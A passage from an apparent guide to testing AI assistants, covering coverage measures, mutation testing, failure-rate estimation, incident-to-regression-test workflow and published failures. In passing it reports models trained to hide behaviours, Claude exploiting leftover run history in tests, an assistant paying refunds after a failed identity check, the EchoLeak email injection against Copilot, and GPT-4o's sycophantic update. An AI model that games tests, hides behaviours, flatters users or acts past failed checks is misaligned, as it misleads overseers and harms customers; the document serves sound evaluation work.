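Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, examined this in models that answer questions about pictures. They changed each picture in five ways, such as blurring it or lowering the contrast, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors or the mistakes that scanning software makes. Each change had four strengths, which gave 20 versions of each picture and 20 of each question, or 400 combined conditions per question. The study produced 2.6 million responses from four models.

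For two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, 26–29% of the questions that passed every single-condition test failed under at least one combination of conditions. Fewer than 0.6% of the tests that combined conditions failed, so an average over all tests would have made the problem look negligible. Testing each question on the strongest version of every combination, 25 tests in all, helped, but 11–14% of the questions that passed them still failed at some other combination of strengths. About 90% of the failures recurred when the tests were rerun, so they were not mainly due to chance.

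Pairwise testing was a poor way to find the vulnerable questions. With 25 tests per question, covering arrays found 53–57% of them. Testing the strongest changes first found 65–68%, and ordering the tests by which combinations had broken other models found about 80%.

One of Wan and Wang's examples suggests why. A model answered "black" to a question when the picture was slightly blurred or when the wording contained scanning errors, but some combinations of the two changed its answer to "brown". Only four of the 400 combinations tested caused this failure, and all four combined blur with scanning errors. A pairwise suite of 25 tests includes that pair once, at one of 16 combinations of strengths, so it had about one chance in four of finding the failure.

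Lanus and Freeman report more encouraging results for a related use, comparing training data with the conditions a system will meet. A model trained to recognise aircraft in images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did no worse on the southern ones. The northern images included a larger share of the pairs of conditions found in the south than the southern images did of those found in the north. This is evidence that missing combinations matter, though image data are quite different from conversations about refunds.

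*ASTRAL* (2025) defines safety coverage for language models over three factors: harm category, writing style (such as slang, technical terms or misspellings), and persuasion technique. It uses combinatorial methods to choose a subset of prompts, and suggests adding the prompt's language as a fourth factor, since a model can be safe in one language and unsafe in another.

The coverage percentage depends entirely on which factors and values are listed. Wording is especially hard to list. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request could make a harmful reply far more likely, but a table of factors would probably have put both versions in the same cell. A suite that runs each pair only once can also miss a failure that occurs in only some runs.

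A failure also takes some work to interpret. In the suite of 16, a failed case contains ten pairs that appear nowhere else, and any of them may be responsible, so the developers have to rerun the case, changing one factor at a time. These extra runs take much less work than testing all 1,024 combinations, so pairwise coverage is still a reasonable minimum for a suite, as long as nobody treats it as a guarantee.

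### Planted faults

A risk table and a list of combinations show what goes into the suite, but not whether the graders would detect a failure. Testers can check the inputs and graders together by deliberately weakening the system and counting how many of the weakened versions the suite detects. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s and call it mutation testing.

The retailer might delete the instruction to verify the customer's identity, let the assistant refund more than the authorised amount, replace the current policy with last year's, or remove the tool for handing a conversation to staff. Suppose it makes 20 versions, each with one such change, and the suite detects 14. The suite scores 70%, and the retailer can write new test cases for the six versions the suite missed.

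Because results vary between runs, the retailer has to decide in advance what counts as detection. It should also include an unchanged copy as a control, since that copy would often be flagged too if any failed case counted as a detection.

The number of defects a suite detects can depend on the rule for counting a detection. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven defects in an airline's customer-service agent. One suite had 50 tasks people wrote for a benchmark, and another had 90 tasks a language model generated from the agent's policy and tools. A defect counted as detected if the suite's pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. Under this rule, the hand-written suite detected none of the seven defects and the generated suite detected one.

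The small number of affected cases explains most of this result. One defect removed the tool for cancelling a reservation. Only 12 of the 90 generated cases needed that tool, and the agent had passed eight of them before the change. All eight then failed, but eight cases out of 90 can lower the overall pass rate by at most 8.9 points, so the defect could not reach the ten-point threshold on its own.

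If *b* of a suite's *N* cases previously passed and involve the part a defect damages, the defect can lower the pass rate by at most *b*/*N*. Developers can calculate this limit before planting the defect. The limit was ten percentage points or less for four of the five defects whose affected cases Yadav could identify. It does not cover chance variation or side effects that nobody has traced to a case.

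On the hand-written suite, the total rose from 25 passes to 27 after the tool was removed, even though the three affected tasks that had previously passed all failed. Other tasks happened to go better. When Yadav reran the affected tasks, two of the three earlier passes turned out to have been luck, so the damage was smaller than it first looked. Still, the weakened agent failed all 21 attempts at the affected tasks.

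The defect was obvious in both suites when looking only at the cases that used the missing tool. The results are therefore better evidence for scoring a suite by group than for writing more cases. They come from a small pilot in which each case ran once and the same model played the agent, the customer and the grader.

Another defect showed that a risk table can have tests in every row and still miss a rule. The model that generated the tests had extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and written three cases for each. It had not extracted the 24-hour cancellation rule, so when Yadav deleted that rule from the policy, none of the 90 cases tested it.

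The one defect that the generated suite detected made the agent transfer every customer to a human. The pass rate fell by 22 points when a language model graded the conversations, but by only 7 when code checked the final state of the database. Many cases still passed the database check because the right outcome was to change nothing, and an agent that transfers every customer changes nothing. The retailer's second kettle case, in which a refund is due, would catch this defect.

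Removing a safeguard can be harder to detect than breaking a function. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, studied systems in which several agents share the work and each may use only certain tools. In one system, an airline's question-answering agent must not change a passenger's seat. The researchers made 1,084 altered versions of ten such systems and ran the tests three times on each version they compared. In 177 versions, at least one test led an agent to use a tool that the original rules forbade.

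Three suites that imitate common practice (a developer's quick check, a random sample, and a set of ordinary tasks) caught between 40% and 56% of the 177. Most ordinary requests give the question-answering agent no reason to change a seat, so they pass whether or not the restriction is in place. A test of the restriction has to ask that agent to change a seat.

A fourth suite, which tried every forbidden pairing of agent and tool, caught all 177 faults. It had to, because the researchers counted only faults that its tests could expose. It was also several times larger than the others in the example they describe, so size explains part of the gap. The ordinary suites did worst on faults that deleted a restriction without expressly allowing the tool, catching 19–28% of them. That range is hard to interpret because the paper states in one place that the tool stays blocked after such a deletion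 and in another that the agent can now use it. The result for the 177 faults is clearer because an agent did make a forbidden call in those cases.

Both studies altered the instructions and tools around a model, but researchers can also plant the fault in the model itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours and not to confess to them, then measured how often different methods of investigation found them. The most effective methods used other models to generate varied prompts. A method's score also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to investigate than models that learned it from demonstrations.

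The same is true of the retailer's 70%, which is a share of 20 faults that its own developers thought of. Developers tend to plant faults they already have tests for. Having different people plant the faults and write the tests helps, and so does copying faults from published incidents. A planted fault may also be harmless. In Yadav's study, deleting the 24-hour rule improved the results on the hand-written tasks that involved it, because the agent had been applying the rule too strictly. Mutation testing also does not directly reveal weaknesses that the unaltered assistant already has.

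An older approach measured coverage inside the model. DeepXplore, a testing method from 2017, counted the share of a neural network's neurons that became active during testing, much as programmers count the lines of code that their tests run. Critics soon found that higher neuron coverage did not reliably mean finding more defects. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of the idea on language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the measure mostly responds to novelty. Coverage was a better measure of how varied a suite was. *RACC* (2026) tries to improve the approach by tracking only internal signals related to safety, which it identifies with a set of harmful prompts. A retailer whose model runs on another company's servers cannot use any of these methods, because it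 cannot see the neurons.

### The rate at which new kinds of failure appear

Each of the measures so far needs a list written in advance. Another approach estimates how much is missing from a list by watching how fast it grows. Suppose the retailer reads 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds 40 failures, which it sorts into 12 kinds. Five kinds appear once, two appear twice, and the other five appear more often. The chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure is about 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%.

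This is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. To see why it works, imagine that any one of the 1,000 sessions had come last. It would have shown a new kind only if its kind appeared in none of the other 999. That is true of five sessions, so a randomly chosen last session has a 5 in 1,000 chance of showing a new kind.

The algebra gives the same answer. Suppose a certain kind of failure appears in a share *a* of all sessions. The chance that it is absent from *n* sessions and then appears in the next one is

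*a* × (1 − *a*)^*n*

and adding this up over all kinds gives the chance that the next session shows a new kind, if no session shows more than one. The chance that the kind appears in exactly one of the first *n* sessions is *n* × *a* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − 1). Adding that up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by *n* leaves

*a* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − 1)

for each kind. The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − *a*, which is close to 1 for rare failures. The calculation needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are.

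*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Its main example is a program that tested an image-reading library by feeding it random variations of picture files. Each path an input could take through the library's code counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The expected wait for a new path had grown from a minute and a half to 15 minutes, which gave the testers a reason to stop.

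The same counts can be used to estimate how many kinds exist in total. If *d* is the number of kinds seen so far, *f*₁ the number seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice, the estimate is roughly

*d* + *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

For the retailer this gives 12 + 25/4, or about 18, so it has seen about two-thirds of the kinds of failure. The chance of seeing a new kind in the next session is still only 0.5%, because the missing kinds are rare. At a million sessions a day, though, that means about 5,000 sessions with a kind of failure that was not in the sample.

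These estimates are rough when the counts are small. If the expected number of kinds seen once is five, a second sample could easily contain two or nine of them. In Böhme's example, the figures at 12 hours give an estimated total of about 6,400 paths, but the estimate after a week was 5,408.

Developers can also plot the number of kinds of failure found against the number of sessions read. This discovery curve rises steeply at first and flattens as new kinds become rarer. Husain and Shankar advise developers to keep reading while new records still reveal new kinds of failure, and the curve can be used to set a numerical threshold for stopping. The retailer, for example, could read until the estimated chance of a new kind is below 0.2%. Böhme repeats the ecologists' usual advice to extend such a curve to no more than twice the number of sessions already observed.

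A variation of the method works when testers have seen no failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if testers sort every run by its behaviour, including harmless behaviour, the chance of seeing a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of seeing a failure. The retailer might sort sessions by the sequence of tools the assistant used. If 40 sequences appeared only once in 1,000 clean sessions, the limit would be 4%, which is much looser than the 0.3% from the rule of three. It also holds only if a failure would produce a new sequence, but the assistant can insult a customer or reveal an address while using its tools in the usual order.

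The estimate holds only while the operational profile stays the same, meaning that sessions resemble those in the sample. Attackers deliberately change that profile. A weakness that ordinary customers would trigger once in ten million sessions hardly affects the estimate, but it may appear hundreds of times a day after a thief finds it and describes it on a forum. Neither its absence from earlier sessions nor a flat discovery curve would have predicted the increase.

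Ordinary changes have a similar effect. If the retailer starts selling gift cards or updates the underlying model, the assistant can fail in ways that were impossible when the sample was taken. In Böhme's example, a sudden change of this sort made the forecast too low. Ten minutes into the test, the inputs had exercised 70.5% of the library's code, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the testing program had changed the inputs it generated in response to what it had found. A red team that adapts would distort the estimate in the same way, so the retailer should calculate it only from sessions drawn at random.

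The most awkward problem is that kinds of failure, unlike most species, have no natural boundaries, so the estimate depends on how the retailer groups failures, even when the assistant stays the same. Suppose each of the five kinds seen once involved a refund to the wrong person, who claimed to be a courier, a son, a neighbour, a colleague or a lawyer. If the retailer treats these as one kind, that kind has appeared five times, no kind has appeared only once, and the estimate falls from 0.5% to zero. If it treats all 40 failures as different, the estimate rises to 4%.

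The retailer can limit the problem by writing the rules for sorting failures before it reads the sessions, and by having two people sort the failures separately. A practical rule is to count two failures as the same kind if the same fix would prevent both. Even then, an estimate can be compared with last month's only if the rules haven't changed. The estimate also ignores severity, so the next new kind of failure may be as minor as a clumsy apology or as serious as a stolen refund.

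### One suite on all four measures

Suppose the retailer fills the gap in its risk table by replacing ten of its 70 policy cases with ten in which a stranger asks for someone else's refund. It still has 200 cases, all in English. It lists five factors with four values each, makes 20 weakened versions of the assistant, and compares its cases with the 12 kinds of failure it found in 1,000 sessions.

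| Measure | Result | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with at least one case | 6 of 6 | None on the list |
| Pairs of conditions | 112 of 160 | Every language except English |
| Planted faults detected | 11 of 20 | Deleted safeguards |
| Kinds of failure seen in sessions that have a case | 9 of 12 | Three known kinds, and perhaps six that nobody has seen |

The suite scores 100%, 70%, 55% and 75%. Averaging these would be meaningless because they are shares of different things. The 75% score depends on how many sessions the retailer has read. It would be 50% if measured against the estimated total of 18 kinds.

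The disagreement between the first and third rows is the most serious. In all ten new cases, the stranger has no order number. The assistant cannot find the order, so it pays nothing, and the cases pass even after the developers delete the identity check. The risk table lists the risk as covered, although no case tests the identity check.

The gap in the second row is the easiest to close. Twelve more cases, four in each of the missing languages, could cover all 48 missing pairs and raise the score to 100%. But if the strangers in those cases also lack an order number, the suite will still miss the deleted identity check. Before adding them, the retailer should rewrite a few of the ten cases so that the stranger quotes a real order number, delete the identity check again, and confirm that the rewritten cases fail.

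## Turning an incident into a regression test, step by step

A customer tells the refund assistant that her nine-day-old kettle no longer heats. She gives her name and order number and asks for the refund on a new card because her old one has expired. The assistant calls the identity tool, which texts a code to the phone number on the account, but the tool times out. The assistant then looks up the order, finds the same name on it, and pays $45 to the new card. She was the real customer, so nobody lost money, but a thief with her name and order number could have got the same refund.

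### Noticing and ranking it

Nothing in the conversation looks like an error. The assistant closed it as resolved and the customer was happy. The retailer finds out only because a clerk who reads a few refund conversations each week notices a payment to someone whose identity was never confirmed.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a production personal-assistant agent. Each continued for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automated indicator looked healthy. People reading the agent's output discovered about 70% of the failures, and the system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none. The tests' share is low partly because any failure they caught early never became an incident.

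The retailer can now search its records for other payments without a confirmed identity. Last month the identity tool timed out in 120 of 20,000 refund conversations, and in 18 of those 120 the assistant paid anyway. That is 15% of timeouts but only 0.09% of refund conversations.

The retailer should rank the incident by what could have happened. Here it could have paid a thief, the most serious harm in its risk table. The low overall rate is not very reassuring, because a thief who learns that the check fails at busy times can send requests then. Until the problem is fixed, the retailer can send all refund requests to staff whenever the identity tool is down.

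### Saving the evidence

The next step is to save the evidence before it disappears. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs: logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system, and information about its tools. The list for the kettle refund is below.

| What to save | In this incident |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received | Instructions, the customer's messages, and the exact text that reported the timeout |
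| Everything the model produced | Replies, tool calls and any written reasoning |
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature and random seed |
| Software around the model | Its version, recent changes, and how it handled the timeout |
| Tools and their state | Tool versions, and the order and payment records before and after |
| Times and identifiers | Timestamps that link the logs to one another |

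Developers can easily forget to restore the tools to their state at the time of the incident. The order record now shows that the customer has had her refund. If the retailer reruns the conversation against today's records, the assistant will find the refund there and refuse to pay, and the developers may wrongly conclude that the problem is fixed.

A missing entry also needs care, because it can mean that something did not happen or that nobody could see it. In the 60-day failure in Wu's collection, the operating system was blocking a backup. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and this empty result was recorded as "normal" during the investigation. Before concluding that no identity check succeeded, the retailer should confirm that its log of those checks was working at the time. Wu would also add to Ezell and colleagues' list how long the failure went unnoticed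 and who noticed it.

### Reproducing it

To reproduce the failure, the developers copy the old records into a sandbox, a test environment where no real money moves, and make the identity tool time out every time. The tool rarely times out on its own, so an unchanged rerun has about a 0.09% chance of repeating the whole sequence, and the retailer would need about 3,300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With the forced timeout, the assistant pays without a confirmed identity in 31 of 200 runs, close to the 15% in the production records. The assistant never does so in 200 runs with the tool working.

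Each run has to start from a clean copy of the sandbox. Otherwise the refund from the first run will still be on record in the second. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of changes left over from earlier runs.

### Replaying part of a run

Even with the timeout forced, the assistant may act differently on each run. *Chronicle* presents software that avoids this by recording a run and later re-executing only chosen parts of it. Developers mark the agent's boundaries, which are the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. Whenever a run crosses a boundary, the software saves the input, the output and details such as the model version.

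In a full replay, every boundary returns its saved output, so the run repeats exactly and needs no model call. In what the paper calls cut-point replay, developers rerun chosen boundaries with new code, and the rest return their saved output.

Suppose the retailer changes its payment tool to refuse any refund without a confirmed identity. The replay supplies the model's recorded request to pay $45 and runs the new payment tool on it. The test passes if the tool refuses. Because the replay actually runs the payment tool, the tool has to be connected to a sandbox.

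The paper tests the method on six recorded incidents. In one, the agent used an order number as the refund amount. In another, it sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when asked to sell about $1,000 worth. The other four were an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a live file. For all six, the test failed on the original code and passed on both the repaired code and a harmless edit.

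A simpler test that replayed every boundary, including the faulty tool, failed all three versions because the replay returned the recorded bad result whatever the new code did.

The paper also made 192 small changes to the six repaired tools, and the tests detected 51 of them. Another 110 did not change the decision on the recorded input, and the remaining 31 affected only details that the tests ignore, such as a status label. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through. But each recording tests only one input, so a recording of a timeout cannot show what the payment tool does when the identity tool returns an empty answer.

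Six incidents are too few to show how often the method would work. Even if they were a random sample of real incidents, six successes out of six would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, by the formula for runs without failures. They were not a random sample, because the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. Each incident also has only three steps, and a simulated model gives the same answer every time. The results show that the mechanism works as designed on simple cases.

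Two of the tool's limits affect the kettle incident. First, in many programs a timeout raises an exception, an error that interrupts the code instead of returning a value, and the tool cannot yet raise a recorded exception again during replay. The retailer can get round this by marking the boundary outside the code that catches the exception, so that the recording contains the text the model received. Second, if the new version tries the identity check three times but the recording contains only one attempt, the replay stops with an error and the retailer has to make a new recording.

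A replay cannot show whether a new model would make the same payment request, because the recorded request came from the old model. The retailer therefore needs two tests. The first replays the unsafe request to check whether the payment tool blocks it. The second runs the real model repeatedly with a forced timeout to measure how often the assistant makes an unsafe request.

### Finding the smallest trigger

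The original conversation had eleven messages, including complaints about waiting and a question about a toaster. The developers remove or change one thing at a time and rerun each version, with these results.

| Version of the case | Runs of 200 that paid without a confirmed identity |
|---|---|
| Whole conversation, identity tool times out | 31 |
| Whole conversation, identity tool works | 0 |
| Timeout, no complaints about waiting | 28 |
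| Timeout, no customer name on the order record | 3 |
| Timeout, a single message with name and order number | 33 |

The complaints made no clear difference, since a gap between 28 and 31 could easily be due to chance. The name on the order record had a large effect. The assistant behaves as if a matching name proves identity, so it usually stops when there is no name to match.

The shortest version that still fails often contains only one message, a matching name and a timeout. It takes less compute to run and is easier to understand than the original. The retailer should still keep the eleven-message version as a second case, because a future model might handle the short request safely and fail only in a long conversation.

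### Naming the failure kind

The useful name for this failure is "acting when a required check returns no result", because "timeout bug" would be too narrow and "wrong refund" too broad. The name also covers an assistant that changes a delivery address after the identity tool fails. Developers can prevent both failures with the same rule in the software.

Wu first sorted incidents by the part of the system where they occurred, then dropped this scheme because the same mechanism kept recurring in unrelated parts. In one case, the developers added a missing line of code to one script, and two days later an automated editing tool made the same mistake in eight others.

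Naming the mechanism also helps with the fix. Wu separates the event that triggers a failure from the flaw that lets it spread and the gap that hides it. In the kettle incident, these are the timeout, a payment tool that accepts unverified requests, and a log that records the conversation as a success. A faster identity tool would reduce timeouts but leave the other two problems in place. According to Wu, every failure that recurred in that system did so after a fix that addressed only the trigger.

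### Writing the pass rule

The retailer writes three conditions for a case in which the identity tool never answers:

1. No payment takes place unless the identity tool has confirmed this customer earlier in the conversation.
2. The assistant does not tell the customer that it has refunded her.
3. The assistant hands the conversation to staff or asks the customer to try again later.

Code can check the first condition from the tool records, and a language model can check the other two. The third allows two responses because both are safe.

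A grader that checks only whether the assistant called the identity tool would pass the run that the retailer is trying to prevent, because in this incident the assistant did call the tool and then ignored the lack of an answer. Anthropic's sample refund test, which is only an illustration, does not specify what the identity check must return.

Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution, a known response that passes every grader. In this case, it is a run in which the assistant retries the identity check, gets no answer and hands the conversation to staff. Writing it shows whether an assistant can pass the test. If the sandbox has no tool for reaching staff and the instructions don't cover trying later, the assistant could fail because of how the test is set up.

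### The danger of the wrong expected behaviour

The quickest way to fill in the expected result is to copy it from the log or have a language model write it, but the test can then require behavior that is wrong. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens in ordinary software by planting 60,780 faults in 145 past code changes from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

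The researchers set aside faults that the libraries' own tests caught and those that a language model could not detect within eight attempts. For the rest, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write regression tests. They gave it the faulty code but not the correct version. This left 16,416 faults with a generated test.

Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of those tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both. In one example, the planted fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the generated test required that error.

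Part of the cause is a common rule that keeps a generated test only if it passes on the current code. When that code is wrong, the rule rejects the tests that would expose the fault. The researchers also followed the tests that enforced a fault through later changes to the libraries, and 83–91% still enforced it at the end.

These percentages do not carry over to AI assistants because the faults were artificial, the programs were ordinary libraries, and one model wrote all the tests. But the same mistake can occur wherever someone takes the expected result from what a system did, and an incident log is an obvious source.

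The retailer already knows that the assistant should not have paid, so it is unlikely to get that part of the test wrong. The greater risk is in details that nobody has questioned, such as the amount. The $45 refund covered the $40 kettle and a $5 delivery charge, which the retailer's policy excludes from refunds. If a developer copies $45 from the log into a test case where the refund is due, the suite will block any later version that correctly pays $40.

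A test that enforces the original fault will pass on the old version and fail on the fixed one, so running each new case on both versions will expose it. This check will not catch the $45, because both versions pay that amount. The developer has to take the figure from the refund policy and have someone who knows the policy check it. Charoosaei and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to compare expected values with the specification rather than the output of the current code.

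### Variants and matching cases

A single test case would protect only against this timeout, so the retailer writes 24 variants in six groups of four. In the first four groups, the customer wants a refund, and the identity tool fails in a different way in each group: it times out, reports that the service is unavailable, returns an empty answer, or replies that the check is still pending. In the fifth group, the customer wants to change a delivery address, and in the sixth, she wants details of an old order. Within each group, the variants differ in the amount, the language and how insistent the customer is.

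The retailer also needs cases in which the assistant should help the customer itself. In one, the identity tool fails at first but confirms the customer on the second attempt, and the assistant must refund exactly $40. In another, the tool is down, but the customer only asks how long she has to return a kettle, and the assistant should answer without checking her identity. An assistant that sends everyone to staff at the first sign of trouble would pass all 24 variants but fail both of these cases.

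### Checking the fix and the test

The developers first add the instruction "If the identity check times out, do not issue a refund." The old version failed the short case in 33 of 200 runs. The new version passes all 200 runs, as well as the two cases in which it should act. The test therefore distinguishes the two versions, and the fix appears to work.

But the retailer has kept two of the six groups, the pending answers and the address changes, hidden from the developers. In the pending cases, the assistant still pays the refund in 9 of 40 runs, because it follows the new instruction literally and the instruction covers only timeouts. It also changes addresses after a timeout, since the instruction mentions only refunds.

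Holding out whole groups exposed the problem. If the retailer had held out one case from each group, the developers would have seen three pending cases and three address changes, and could have written an instruction for each. The fix might then have passed every held-out case without covering any failure of the identity tool that the retailer had not listed.

The second fix is in the software. The payment, address and order-details tools now reject any request unless the identity tool has returned "confirmed" for that customer. The developers also keep an instruction, because an assistant whose request is blocked may still tell the customer that the money is on its way. Since the developers have now seen how the held-out groups failed, they move those groups into the ordinary suite, and the retailer writes new ones to hold out. One of the new groups could test cases where the confirmation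 belongs to a different customer.

The last check is to break the fix on purpose. In Wu's system, 67 automated checks had been running empty code for months and always passing. The mistake was discovered when someone deliberately introduced a fault and a new check did not detect it. The retailer should remove the new rule from a copy of the payment tool and confirm that the replay test fails. The test with the real model may still pass because the instruction alone could prevent most of the payments, which is a good reason to keep a separate test for each safeguard.

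### An owner and a release gate

In a guide to running tests automatically, Anthropic's online academy recommends that the team responsible for an incident write its test, which then stays in the suite. It also suggests measuring how long an incident takes to become a permanent test. For the kettle incident, the team that runs the payment tool would write the test. The test's record should include the team's name, the date of the incident and the reason for each condition, so that someone who sees the test fail in two years knows whom to ask.

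The replay test is fast and gives the same result each time, so the retailer can run it after every code change and block the change if the test fails. The test with the real model runs before each release, and whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change. Because paying the wrong person is so serious, the retailer runs the short case 30 times and blocks the release if the assistant pays even once. If the old behaviour came back at its old rate of 15%, this check would catch it 99% of the time.

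### How well such checks prevent repeats

Few developers have published evidence on whether this work helps, but there is some from Wu's agent. Its operators reviewed their first 15 incidents and concluded that their automated checks could not have caught any of them beforehand, although the checks could have given a partial warning in two cases. In 12 of the 15, the checks had missed a type of problem that nobody had thought of. The operators judged that the checks they added afterwards would stop the same kind of failure, at least in large part, in 13 cases.

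Wu concludes that such checks prevent old failures from returning but do not predict new ones. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Wu is the paper's only author and also built and runs the system. The paper covers eight weeks of one agent on one computer. Claude helped write both the incident reports and the paper, and nobody independent classified the incidents. The 13 successes are also the operators' judgement of what the new checks would do, not a count of failures they stopped.

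### Legal duties after an incident

The retailer does all this by choice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, although providers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, so it might cover the company that provides the retailer's model, but not the retailer.

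The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company that signs the code to report a serious incident involving its model within two to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The company must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In November 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports, according to MLex (2025).

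The final report must contain a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. This is most of what a developer would need to write a regression test, but the code's commitments on risk assessment and incident reporting do not require developers to write one.

Under the European code, a company must carry out a full new risk assessment, including tests of the model, if a serious incident or near miss materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It need not repeat parts of the old assessment that still hold. The company could meet this duty with one round of new tests and never run them again. Following the code does not determine what a company must do under California's SB 53, which is a separate law.

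### What the retailer cannot keep as it was

The code also tells companies to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. A regression test may last as long, and many more people will read it, so it should not contain the customer's name, phone number or card details.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period, with extensions for investigations that need more time, and including only redacted versions in incident reports. They cite Anthropic as an example of current practice; it stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The longest failure in Wu's collection went unnoticed for 60 days, so under that limit the log of a similar failure could be deleted before anyone looked for it. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, so they would have to rely on their own records.

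Blacking out the personal details could ruin the test. The kettle failure depends on the name in the message matching the name on the order. If both became "[removed]" and the assistant no longer treated them as a name, the failure would largely disappear. The retailer should invent a customer, use her name in both places, and rerun the case to confirm that the old version still fails about 15% of the time. The tool in *Chronicle* redacts secrets and personal data before it saves a recording, but preserves the structure that the tests check.

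A test can catch a real leak using invented data. Anthropic's online academy gives the example of an insurer whose coding agent must not write customers' details to a log. Someone deletes the instruction that forbids this, and an existing privacy check still passes because nobody has labelled the relevant field as personal. A second check processes an invented claim, finds the invented customer's name and phone number in the log, and blocks the change.

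Suppose the assistant tells a customer how to make a poisonous gas from two cleaning products. The test needs only the request and a rule for recognising a dangerous answer, so the retailer should lock the original reply away, or delete it once the investigation is over and no law requires keeping it. If even the request is too dangerous to share, testers can use a harmless substitute of similar form. The European code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of testing methods. Passing the substitute is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may still fail to recognise the danger in the real request.

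Sometimes a developer has only a brief public report about another company's system. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public notices described what happened but left out the logs, the model's reasoning and details of Copilot's defences, so outsiders could not tell exactly why the attack worked or whether the fix was adequate.

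Databases of AI incidents often contain even less, because many entries come from news articles. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, but a database might record both only as collisions. A developer who wrote a test from such an entry could easily test for the wrong cause.

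The retailer can still learn from a report like the one on EchoLeak. Its assistant also reads messages from strangers, so the retailer can write a test case in which a customer's message contains hidden instructions to reveal another customer's address. It cannot confirm that the case would have failed on the old Copilot, so it should record in the test's description that the case is a reconstruction. It can, however, switch off its own filter for such instructions in a sandbox and check whether the case then fails.

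## What published incidents show about the suites that missed them

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of failures that their own tests missed. Some were missed because no test case covered them, others because the suite had too few runs to reveal them, and others because the test setting differed from production. In two incidents, people also saw a warning before release but went ahead.

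### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI considers this a safety concern because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Engineers changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

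OpenAI's automated tests of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly had good results. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also talked to it at length, and some thought it felt slightly off.

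None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI had to weigh good scores against a few testers' impressions and went with the scores, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, largely matches OpenAI's own account. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version too readily prolonged conversations and praised users. OpenAI was still developing a sycophancy test, but the risk was already well known, since Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. If OpenAI had listed its own rules and counted the tests for each, as Moshood and colleagues did with the claims in system cards, it would have found no tests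 for sycophancy.

The A/B test was misleading, because people tend to like flattery and the fault probably improved the result. OpenAI suspects a similar problem in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' judgement and the A/B results were good. This second change may matter more than the new tests, because OpenAI had used its existing tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch, and a sycophancy test used the same way might have made no difference.

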